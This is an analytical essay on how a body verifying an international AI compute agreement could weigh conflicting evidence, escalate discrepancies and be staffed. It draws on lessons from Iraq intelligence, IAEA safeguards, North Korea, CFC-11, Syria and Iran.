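American intelligence on Iraq shows what can happen when analysts overestimate how many sources they have. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the factories to the UN Security Council and cited four human sources.

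A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the failure and reported in 2005. It found that virtually all the information on the mobile factories came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who was a fabricator. German intelligence officers questioned him and shared what he said, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports based on it. One of Powell's other sources was a defector whom the same agency had declared a fabricator in May 2002. His report still appeared in the October estimate because nobody had withdrawn it.

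Analysts had independent evidence against Curveball's account. Satellite images of the site he described showed a wall that would have blocked the vehicles he claimed to have seen entering. The commission reported that analysts explained the wall away by suggesting that Iraq had put up a temporary one to deceive them. Deception was possible, but analysts who accept it without further evidence can fit any image to the story, so they can no longer use the images to test it.

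The commission also found a subtler mistake in how analysts read images of suspected chemical weapons sites. They thought activity there had increased, but American satellites had also begun photographing the sites more often. Anyone who buys weekly images of a data center after years of monthly ones will probably see more lorries, even if traffic has not changed.

The claim that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger followed a similar pattern. From late 2001 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA several reports of a sale, and in October 2002 papers describing it reached the US embassy in Rome. The papers seemed to support the reports, but they were forged, and the CIA later concluded that the reports had been based on them.

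The United States gave copies to the IAEA in February 2003. The agency's experts compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found errors in the letterheads, names and signatures. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left that post about a decade earlier. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq began, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic. He added that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

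Exposing a forgery discredits only the claims that depend on it. Lord Butler's official British review concluded in 2004 that the government had separate intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and that the government's claim that Iraq had *sought* uranium in Africa was well-founded. That claim was weaker than a claim that Iraq had bought uranium, and it needed its own evidence.

In a 2004 report, the US Senate's intelligence committee criticised analysts for "layering", which meant basing new judgments on earlier ones without carrying forward the doubts about them. An AI data center estimate could go wrong in the same way if an analyst inferred the chip type from sales data, used that to calculate the number of chips, and gave a colleague only the final number.

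### Formal methods for combining evidence

One way to make such dependencies explicit is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which claims and observations depend on which others, with a probability attached to each link. In a network for Abilene, analysts would draw arrows from Crusoe's design to each of the three figures that depend on it, so the calculation would not count them as three separate confirmations.

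*Utilization of Extended Bayesian Networks in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Van Eeckhout, Leishman and Gibson, 2009), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a tool that combines sensor readings and intelligence reports in this way. It can estimate, for example, the probability that a facility is processing nuclear fuel. *Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information* (2013), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports work on several linked models instead of one large one, so that each specialist can cover the part of a nuclear programme they understand.

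The main difficulty is finding the probabilities. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which includes a case study of nuclear disarmament inspections, notes that data for learning them are hard to find in this field. Experts can supply estimates instead, and *Developing a Validation Methodology for Expert-Informed Bayesian Network Models* (2014) covers how to check models built this way. AI verification would have even less experience to draw on, since no AI agreement has yet produced a list of known violators.

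Another approach, Dempster-Shafer theory, lets analysts leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose an informant they consider 60% reliable reports a hidden site. They assign 60% of their belief to "hidden site" and leave 40% undecided, instead of treating it as a 40% chance that no site exists. If a second, independent informant who is 50% reliable reports the same thing, the undecided part falls to 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and the support for a hidden site rises to 80%.

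This flexibility is useful because the evidence in this field is often incomplete. *An evidential evaluation of nuclear safeguards* (2019) uses the theory to handle missing values, and *Hints and Evidence* applies it to designing arms control treaties when there is little performance data. *A cumulative belief degree approach for nuclear safeguards evaluation* uses a related method to combine several experts' judgments.

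The usual formula still assumes independent sources. If both informants had heard the story from the same person, the 80% would be wrong. The formula can also hide a conflict between sources. Suppose the second informant instead says there is no site. The analysts then have 30% of their belief on an impossible combination, and the formula discards that share and scales up the rest. The result is 43% for a hidden site, 29% against and 29% undecided (rounded). A reader who saw only those numbers would not learn how sharply the informants had disagreed, which is what an investigator would most want to know.

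IAEA staff have written about more practical uses of software. *Data Fusion at Scale* (Claude, Coyne and Calle, 2017) reports that the teams that evaluate states face exponential growth in the volume and variety of data, and discusses tools for storing it, processing it and extracting what matters. For AI, formal methods would probably be most useful as a record of reasoning. Two analysts who disagree about a site could compare their diagrams and find the link on which they differ.

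### How the IAEA reaches a yearly conclusion

The IAEA's present method grew out of an earlier failure in Iraq, where inspectors missed a programme that did exist. Before 1991 the agency focused on the material and facilities that states had declared. After the discovery of Iraq's undeclared programme, the agency conceded in its annual statement that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection". In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct.

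The agency now draws a conclusion about each state every year. For a state that has placed all its nuclear material under safeguards, as most have, the work has five main steps:

1. The agency starts from three objectives common to all such states: detecting the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.
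2. Analysts work out every technically feasible path by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, including paths that combine declared and secret steps.
3. The agency chooses inspections and desk research that cover those paths.
4. A team compares the results with the state's declarations and all other relevant information. Training slides from the IAEA list its questions: is the information consistent, is the picture of the nuclear programme complete, and is there enough information to draw a conclusion?
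5. The agency's staff draw the conclusion, and the director general presents it to the board in an annual statement.

The IAEA's narrower conclusion about a state is that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. The agency must reach this before it can consider the broader conclusion, which also covers undeclared material and activities. It first published a broader conclusion for two states in its report for 1999, after both had accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The agency worded it cautiously, saying it had found "no indication" of diversion or of undeclared activity. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) says that the agency can offer credible but not absolute assurance.

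The broader conclusion means the agency can inspect a state's declared material less intensively, because it is more confident that the state has no secret plant for turning nuclear material into a weapon. By 2014 the agency had a customised inspection plan for each of 53 states that had received this conclusion. Two states with similar reactors could get different amounts of inspection because analysts had judged the evidence about them differently.

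### The dispute over judgment

Some governments objected when the agency explained its plans to extend customised inspection to more states. Several board members asked for clarification in September 2013, and Russia was the most prominent critic. Critics feared that officials would rely on subjective judgments or on intelligence supplied by a state's rivals, and that politically unpopular countries would face more inspections than others with the same legal duties.

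The agency held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 and published a long reply. It said the approach gave neither states nor the agency any new rights or obligations. Staff would use uniform processes and treat states with the same type of agreement consistently and without discrimination. Counting nuclear material and checking those counts on site would remain the core of the work. The agency also listed six factors on which it could base differences between states:

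- the type of agreement in force and the conclusion the agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear facilities and technical capabilities
- the ability of its national authority to account for nuclear material
- the agency's ability to use certain inspection methods there
- the nature and extent of the state's cooperation
- the agency's past experience in the state

This reply largely answers the charge that the agency was rewriting its legal powers, but it is less convincing on whether states are treated equally. A uniform process can produce very different results if its inputs require judgment, and "cooperation" is harder to measure than the number of reactors. A state that insists on its legal rights might seem uncooperative to one official and careful to another.

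Identical inspections would not be a good solution either. Before 1991 the agency followed a more mechanical approach centred on declared facilities, and it missed Iraq's secret programme. Fixed quotas also let a violator predict where inspectors will go. Hibbs and colleagues, who include Russian and American experts, argue that the agency's credibility depends on clear procedures that lead to impartial and technically sound conclusions, but they do not call for a return to the old system.

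Specialists have continued to study the dispute. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, a project that brought Russian and American experts together, covered both how the IAEA draws conclusions and how it uses third-party information. The same questions would arise immediately in an AI agreement between the United States and China, particularly if one government supplied satellite images or intelligence about the other.

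A verifying body for AI could reduce suspicion by agreeing in advance on the factors it will weigh and recording how each one affected its decisions. It could also tell the inspected state where each piece of evidence came from, unless doing so would endanger an informant. If two countries with the same number of chips then received different numbers of visits, each could see which factor caused the difference and challenge it.

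## What to do when the sources disagree

Analysts will sometimes still have a discrepancy after weighing their sources, meaning a difference that measurement error does not explain. Most discrepancies have innocent causes. Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that states' reports contain many mistakes and that closer investigation normally clears them up (IAEA, 1993). A verifying body therefore needs a procedure that starts quietly and becomes more forceful only if the discrepancy persists.

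### From discrepancy to finding

| Step | The choice | Cost if the party is honest | Cost of waiting if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the data | Whether a second analyst should start afresh | Almost none, since nobody outside knows | A few days |
| Ask for an explanation | How much of the evidence to show | Some work and mild embarrassment | The violation continues |
| Request documents or a visit | Which records and rooms, and by what date | Some secrets revealed | Time to move equipment or rewrite records |
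| Inspect at short notice | Whether to use a legal right the state may defy | An open quarrel and more secrets revealed | The evidence may disappear |
| Report to the governing body | Whether to allege a violation or only an inability to verify | Sanctions on an innocent party, and less trust in the verifying body | Other parties lose time to respond |

A rule from decision theory can help with the timing. Let *p* be the probability that the party is violating the agreement, *F* the harm of taking a step against an honest party, and *D* the harm of failing to take it against a violator. The step is worth taking when *pD* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means:

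*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *D*)

Suppose a missed violation does 20 units of harm, a written question to an honest operator does 1, and a public accusation against an innocent state does 80. The body should then ask the question whenever *p*, the probability of a violation, is above about 5%, but make the accusation only when *p* is above 80%. Governments would disagree about these invented values, but the same evidence can clearly justify a question without justifying an accusation.

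The hardest choice in the second step is how much evidence to show the operator. Sharing the satellite image lets an honest operator point out the analyst's mistake, but it also lets a dishonest one invent a story that fits the image. The verifying body can ask for a full set of records before it says which figure it doubts.

In the last step, the body can report either that a party broke the agreement or only that it could not verify the party's compliance. The second finding needs much less proof, because a dated list of requests and refusals is enough. But it matters only if the agreement requires parties to give access, so that a refusal is itself a breach.

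Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. Under his proposal, a jointly run secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and requests managed access when they conflict. Managed access lets inspectors in but allows the host to cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection.

### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

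North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, included less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. The government said it had extracted all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the nuclear waste that extracting it should have left behind. The two didn't match, and the analysis indicated that plutonium had been extracted several times, not once. Blix compared the samples to two gloves from different pairs, which implied that more plutonium and more waste existed. The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

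North Korea offered innocent explanations. It argued that its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank, and that inspectors had admitted their own calculations might be wrong (United Nations, 1995). Inspectors could have tested these claims with samples from the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Similarly, AI chips are much easier to hide than their cooling equipment.

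The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two sites that looked like waste stores. Two agency officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building containing military equipment. Images taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, images from that autumn showed workers covering the ground with earth, removing the road and planting trees.

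Blix escalated gradually. At a meeting that began on 30 November 1992, he asked for an informal visit because he thought North Korea would accept it more readily than a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits when the IAEA considers its information inadequate. The agency had never demanded a special inspection at an undeclared site. Blix sent a mission in January and formally demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying that the two sites were military. According to the IAEA, it later offered arrangements to protect any military aspects of the sites, but North Korea still refused.

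In late February the agency's experts showed the images to its governing board in a closed session, and the board agreed without a vote to call for access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and separately found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. In May the Security Council invited North Korea to comply.

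North Korea suspended its withdrawal but kept obstructing inspectors. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that made it virtually impossible to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. A deal with the United States that October froze the known plants but postponed inspection of the two sites for at least five years. The deal broke down before inspectors reached the sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

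The agency detected the false declaration within months of its first inspections, but it had no way to make North Korea open the sites. If the agency had demanded access sooner, North Korea might still have refused, but it would have had less time to disguise the sites with landscaping. An AI agreement could also prohibit such concealment. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 33 arms control treaties, held at the Alva Myrdal Centre of Uppsala University in Sweden, which contains seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two parties.

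### A banned gas from eastern China

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments had declared almost no production since 2006.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The most likely cause was 13,000 tonnes a year of new emissions, give or take 5,000. Old refrigerators and foam still leak the gas, but the team thought leaks alone could not explain the increase in emissions.

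These measurements suggested that eastern Asia was a source but could not identify a country with confidence. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to Chinese foam makers and reported in July that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used stations in South Korea and Japan to locate more of the emissions. The stations recorded peaks when the wind came from China, and computer models traced the air back to its likely origin. The team attributed an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

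The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors, so Chinese officials inspected the factories themselves. They closed some illegal producers but reported finding far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied. Global emissions then fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed a large drop in emissions from eastern China, which strengthens the case that enforcement there helped reduce them.

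Emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone published atmospheric evidence of the discrepancy. Part of the increase could not be located from that evidence, because the stations covered only some of the world's industrial regions. But scientists in several countries could check the data, and the same instruments were later used to test whether the problem had been fixed.

### Syria's chemical declaration

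Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by early 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that the declared stock had been destroyed.

OPCW experts soon doubted that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. From 2014 a special team visited sites, interviewed officials and took samples. Some samples from a military research site contained traces of nerve agents, although Syria had declared no nerve agent work there. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but its answers often raised new questions. It also refused a visa to one of the team's lead experts, which delayed consultations for long periods. In late 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still unresolved.

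Meanwhile, chemical attacks continued. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate soon afterwards. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as an example of non-compliance.

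The questions remained open until the Syrian government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited inspectors in, and by the following spring the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites were connected with the old chemical weapons programme. The former government had declared 27 production facilities. These figures are not directly comparable, because a suspected site might have been a laboratory or a storage site.

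Eleven years of access on the government's terms led to the destruction of a large stockpile, but did not produce a complete declaration. An organisation that had refused to work with a dishonest declaration might have achieved less.

### Iran after June 2025

Iran is in two disputes. The older one began when inspectors found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board decided that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate over such sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined later that month. The attacks started the second dispute, over access to the bombed sites.

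The board took almost 15 months to act on its own finding. Its rules require it to report such a breach to the Security Council, but it deferred the report in June and September 2025 to give Iran time to change course, according to a statement by the UK government (2026). In September 2026 it voted to report Iran, with 23 in favour and China, Russia and Niger against (AP, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). The delay left room for diplomacy, but Iran did not resolve the questions about the traces in that time.

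The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, is confidential, but journalists have seen it. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September and no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. It proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return.

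Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A declaration without a location gives inspectors very little to check, so an AI agreement should require coordinates and a floor plan for each declared site.

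Satellite images replaced some of the inspectors' work. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes how Iran told the agency of an attack on a heavy water plant on 27 March and commercial images confirmed severe damage two days later. In February, satellite images had also shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran stored enriched uranium. The agency used these images to support a request for access, which Iran refused.

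Images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA estimates that on the day the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. That was a very good count for that day, but the agency can no longer say how much of this uranium there is or where it is. It has also lost track of the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Since 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make them, and satellites had failed to fill that gap even before the war.

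Analysts monitoring a data center would face the same problem if inspectors lost access for a month. Images might show lorries leaving, but nobody outside could tell whether they carried chips or rubbish.

Iran's refusal alone is poor evidence that it has moved the uranium. Its officials told the agency that normal inspections would conflict with its security while threats continued, and Israel and the United States had already bombed declared sites. A government asked to declare its AI data centers might also worry about giving rivals a list of targets. But without access, its rivals cannot tell whether it is frightened or dishonest. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Five months later four Western governments were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy,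 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

### What made a contradiction productive

| Case | Who held the contrary evidence | Who could examine it | Access that followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | IAEA (samples), United States (images) | Board members, in closed session | None at the two sites | Known plants frozen for some years |
| CFC-11 | Scientists in several countries, a campaign group | Anyone | Chinese officials inspected Chinese companies | Emissions fell |
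| Syria | OPCW | OPCW members, through reports | Visits on the government's terms | Declared stock destroyed, other questions open for years |
| Iran | IAEA (samples), commercial satellite companies | Board members for samples, anyone for many of the images | Bushehr only | Uranium stock unverified |

Evidence was hardest to dismiss when the accuser did not control it. In North Korea, the IAEA's own samples had exposed a problem before the American images arrived, so the case did not depend on trusting the United States. In the CFC-11 case, even the Chinese government could repeat the scientists' analysis. A verifying body can test intelligence only if it receives it. The IAEA, for example, exposed the forged Niger papers only after it obtained copies.

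But access to a site, or to images of it, did not guarantee an answer. Anyone can buy satellite images of Isfahan, but the contents of the tunnels there remain unknown. Inspectors had some access in Syria for years, but the government decided what to tell them.

The CFC-11 case probably ended better than the North Korean and Syrian cases because private companies seem to have done most of the illegal work. The Chinese government could punish those companies without admitting a violation of its own, while North Korea and Syria would have had to confess to secret state programmes. This suggests that a body verifying AI commitments will get more help from governments with smuggled chips or an unregistered private cluster than with a hidden military project. It could make cooperation easier by first asking the government to investigate by a deadline, then repeating its own measurement.

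These four famous cases are also a biased sample, because discrepancies that operators explain quickly are rarely written about. The early steps of the procedure may therefore work much better than these cases suggest, particularly for clerical errors.

### Why states do not request challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to offer a strong remedy for refusals. Any member that suspects another of violating it can request a challenge inspection, which Wasil and colleagues describe as taking place at 12 hours' notice, with no right of refusal for the target. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so one powerful ally cannot block it alone.

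Even so, no member has requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to the politics of accusing another state, observing that states do not invoke the right when a great power backs the violator.

The procedure also gives an accuser reasons to hesitate. The accuser has to present the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an informant or a satellite's abilities. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, and the Council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. The accused can also request an inspection in return. A government with good intelligence may therefore prefer to keep watching instead.

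The right to request an inspection may be useful even though no state has used it, because it could deter some violations or encourage states to settle doubts privately. The OPCW has also used gentler methods, such as the special team in Syria. But nobody has tested how a state would behave when inspectors arrived.

The treaty gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them inside the site. If an AI agreement allowed the same delay, the operator of a data center with 40,000 H100s in servers of eight would need to remove 46 servers an hour to empty it in that time, and inspectors at the gate could check departing vehicles. Deleting the records of a training run would take much less time, so the agreement would need inspectors to hold hashes of those records beforehand.

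### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering some inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and an unusual pattern of computing in the data would lead to an inspection. States could still request inspections, and the largest sites would still receive routine visits. The proposal depends heavily on what counts as unusual enough to trigger an inspection, but leaves that to future work.

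The false-alarm example shows why. If the network ran that test, which flagged 5% of honest sites, on 1,000 sites every month and the errors were unrelated, it would order about 600 unnecessary inspections a year. An honest site would have a 46% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). Four teams each making three visits a week could carry them all out, so the staff costs would be bearable. The bigger problem would be that inspectors would learn secrets at hundreds of innocent sites, and governments might well abandon the system for that reason.

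A stricter trigger would reduce this burden but miss more violators. Suppose the test gives each site a score, and the scores of honest sites and violators form two bell curves of equal width. If the network raises the threshold until only one honest site in 1,000 triggers an alarm each month, unnecessary inspections fall to about 12 a year, but the share of violators caught drops from 90% to about 43%.

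In practice the same errors would often recur from month to month, which makes false alarms easier to handle. A site with unusual cooling would trigger the alarm every month for the same reason, and inspectors could record that reason on their first visit. But a violator with good camouflage would also go undetected every month.

The parties could preserve the main advantage of the proposal by making the early steps automatic as well. One anomaly would trigger a standard request to the operator for an explanation. If a second, unrelated measurement also looked wrong, inspectors would visit the site unless a large majority of the governing body voted to stop them. In the example, requiring both measurements to look wrong would flag 2.5 honest sites a month and still catch 81% of violators. The body could also order some visits at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

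Publishing the formula for an automatic trigger lets a violator stay just below the threshold, but keeping it secret may lead governments to suspect that someone has tuned it against them. The parties could publish the method and show the exact threshold only to a few experts from each side.

They also do nothing about a state that refuses the inspection. The case then goes to governments, and a patron can still protect the violator. After the vote on Iran, FDD, an American think tank that favours pressure on Tehran, did not expect China and Russia to support new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

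### A 50-megawatt site with cooling for 90

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A party declares a data center with 50 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 42,000 H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each. In a new satellite image, analysts count 60 chillers that can each remove 1.65 megawatts of heat. With the usual overhead factor of 1.1, that is enough cooling for 90 megawatts of IT power, or about 75,000 H100s.

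The analysts first ask a colleague who hasn't seen the declaration to recount the chillers, and the colleague gets the same result. Their estimate is 1.8 times the declared figure, while Epoch AI's range suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an overestimate this large would occur at about one honest site in 80. That would be about six among 500 declared sites, so the discrepancy does not yet justify an accusation.

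Older images show that the site had only 34 chillers until 20 days before the new image, which the same method converts to 51 megawatts. The method was therefore accurate at this site before the operator added 26 more chillers, so a measurement error looks unlikely. The extra chillers could still be spares, or the operator could have installed them early for an expansion.

The images can also be used to set a deadline for resolving the disagreement. The additional cooling could serve about 33,000 undeclared chips, which would need 88 days to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If they started as soon as the chillers appeared, they could finish 68 days after the new image.

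On day 7 the verifying body asks the operator for an explanation and its electricity bills. It attaches the image, which anyone could buy, so showing it reveals no secret. The operator replies on day 17 that the new chillers are spares for hot weather. Its bills show a steady 60 megawatts from the grid, which is what a site with 50 megawatts of IT power and typical overheads should draw.

This supports the operator's account, but grid bills do not cover electricity generated on site, such as the power from xAI's turbines. The analysts find a permit for 50 megawatts of gas generators. They ask for the gas supplier's records, which arrive on day 31 and show that the generators have been running day and night, which spare chillers do not explain. The body asks to visit immediately, and the operator offers a date six weeks later.

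By then the hidden chips could have been running for 93 days and completed about 3.1 million chip-days, more than the 2.9 million required for a prohibited run. The body therefore uses its right to inspect within five days.

On day 36 inspectors find 33,000 H100s in a hall that the operator rents to another company. The operator says it thought it had to declare only its own chips. The declaration was incomplete, so the party has broken its reporting duty whatever the operator intended. The chips could have done at most 1.8 million chip-days of work, too little for a full prohibited run. But they could have done part of a larger run, so the inspectors secure the tenant's records and checkpoints and compare them with its declared work.

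If the operator had refused entry, the verifying body could have reported on day 38 that it could not verify the declaration. It would have attached the images, the gas records and the dates of its requests, but would not have alleged a prohibited training run, because it had no evidence of one. The agreement could specify that the other parties then count the site as holding 75,000 chips and stop supplying its operator until inspectors get in. The parties would have had at least 30 days before the hidden chips could finish a run.

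## The institution: mandate, staff, secrecy and first steps

The verifying body in that example could ask for electricity bills, enter a data center within five days and report a refusal to every party. Nobody has such powers over AI today. An agreement would have to create them, and its backers would have to find people able to use them and persuade rival governments to let those people near their secrets.

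### Powers and findings

The founding text should explicitly allow the body to use declarations, open sources and its own measurements, because a suspected state will otherwise object to the evidence instead of answering it. North Korea did this in 1993, when it objected to the IAEA's use of satellite images from a hostile country. Governments would also need laws requiring private companies to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out in the notes to their draft agreement that the United States passed such a law in 1998, after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

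Analysts should work separately from the governments that decide how to respond. In the rule for timing each step against a suspected violator, analysts estimate *p*, the probability of a violation, while governments judge *F*, the harm of a false accusation, and *D*, the harm of a missed violation. An official who did both jobs and wanted to avoid a diplomatic quarrel could report a lower *p* without anyone outside noticing.

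Existing organisations differ on who draws conclusions from the evidence. IAEA staff draw a conclusion about each state, and governments decide what to do about it. The CTBTO sends its station data to all its members and leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. This approach avoids arguments about whether the staff are impartial, but it works because seismic readings contain few secrets. Readings from inside a data center could contain many, so most parties to an AI agreement would have to rely on the staff's conclusion.

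The parties could agree on the rule for reaching it in advance. An invented example:

- Staff choose between "consistent with the declaration", "unresolved" and "inconsistent".
- "Inconsistent" requires two sources that no single fault or government could have corrupted, and one of them must be the body's own measurement.
- Any analyst may attach a dissent.
- The director general sends the finding to all parties on the same day, and no government may edit or delay it.

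Under this rule, a rival's satellite photographs could lead to an inspection but could never produce a finding of inconsistency on their own.

The body also needs laboratories. The OPCW sends samples from a suspected attack to at least two laboratories in different countries, so that neither can decide the result alone. The body's laboratories would test models, repeat segments of declared training runs, and take apart a few chips and monitoring devices to look for tampering. At $30,000 a chip, 1,000 H100s for the re-runs would cost about $30 million, and a second set in another country would double that.

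### What 33 treaties show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from the 33 treaties in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, which date from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished three arrangements: the parties inspect each other, the treaty creates a new organisation, or an existing organisation lends its inspectors.

Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often. The researchers see this as a strong precedent for an institutional inspectorate in a multilateral AI treaty. However, the multilateral rate is still below half, and the figures only show which inspectors states chose. They don't measure how well the inspections worked.

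Their practical argument for a single inspecting organisation is stronger. If 30 countries all inspected one another, they would need 870 separate inspection arrangements (30 × 29), whereas a single organisation would need 30. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as political than another country's.

Ten clauses in the database, all from bilateral treaties, forbid interference with national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence tools). Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend such a clause for a multilateral AI treaty. Their claim that this would be novel is doubtful, because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 nuclear test ban, both multilateral, contain similar promises. The recommendation is still sensible, since a party could otherwise jam a satellite or hide its cooling units under a roof without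 breaking any rule.

Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from a rival state. The researchers' proposed hybrid relies on this strength. Its first layer is the Global AI Monitoring Network, which could trigger inspections automatically. The second is site visits, and the third is a right to challenge inspections. The new organisation would resemble the OPCW in how it involves industry and the CTBTO in how it monitors.

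The comparison with the CTBTO makes the proposal look stronger than it is. A seismic station in Australia can record a nuclear test in another country whether or not that country cooperates. The AI network would rely on electricity, export and cloud records that governments and companies would have to hand over. Much of its data would therefore be continuous declarations, which inspectors would still have to check.

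### Inspectors and their pay

The number of inspections need not be an obstacle. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Pilz and Heim's highest estimate of the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023 was similar, at 1,325. The OPCW operates with around 100 inspectors.

Recruiting people with the right skills would be harder. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior machine learning engineer working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors than for AI engineers.

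Many tasks don't need a frontier engineer, since a technician can count chips and install meters. Suppose the body needs 50 specialists who can read training code and spot a false record. Paying each $500,000 instead of $130,000 would cost an extra $18.5 million a year, about 1.5% of the price of the 40,000 H100s in a single large data center. Governments could easily afford this. The common pay scale that UN organisations follow is more likely to be the obstacle, so the agreement should exempt technical posts from it.

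The OPCW also limits most careers there to seven years, and it already loses expertise as a result. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn an AI organisation against copying this. They estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so seven years would cover 3 to 14 cycles, and some turnover would keep the staff's knowledge current. But staff who leave take companies' secrets with them. Banning them from working for a competitor for a year or two would reduce that risk, though staff would probably ask for higher salaries in return.

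Governments or companies could lend engineers free of charge. This is the cheapest solution, but the engineers' careers would still depend on the parties they were inspecting.

### Who should do the inspecting

| Option | Precedent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new organisation | OPCW | Rules and staff suited to AI | Governments must negotiate it from nothing |
| An existing organisation | IAEA | Experienced inspectors and established legal protections | Little AI expertise, and old disputes come with it |
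| Rivals inspect each other | 1987 missile treaty | Each government trusts its own inspectors | Other countries are left out, and every visit is a chance to spy |
| Accredited private auditors | Financial auditing | Can begin without a treaty | Auditors may depend on the companies they check |

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres both spoke favourably of an AI body modelled on the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reject giving the IAEA itself extra duties. They also consider arms control in general an imperfect guide, because AI has civilian uses, its experts are expensive, and it changes quickly.

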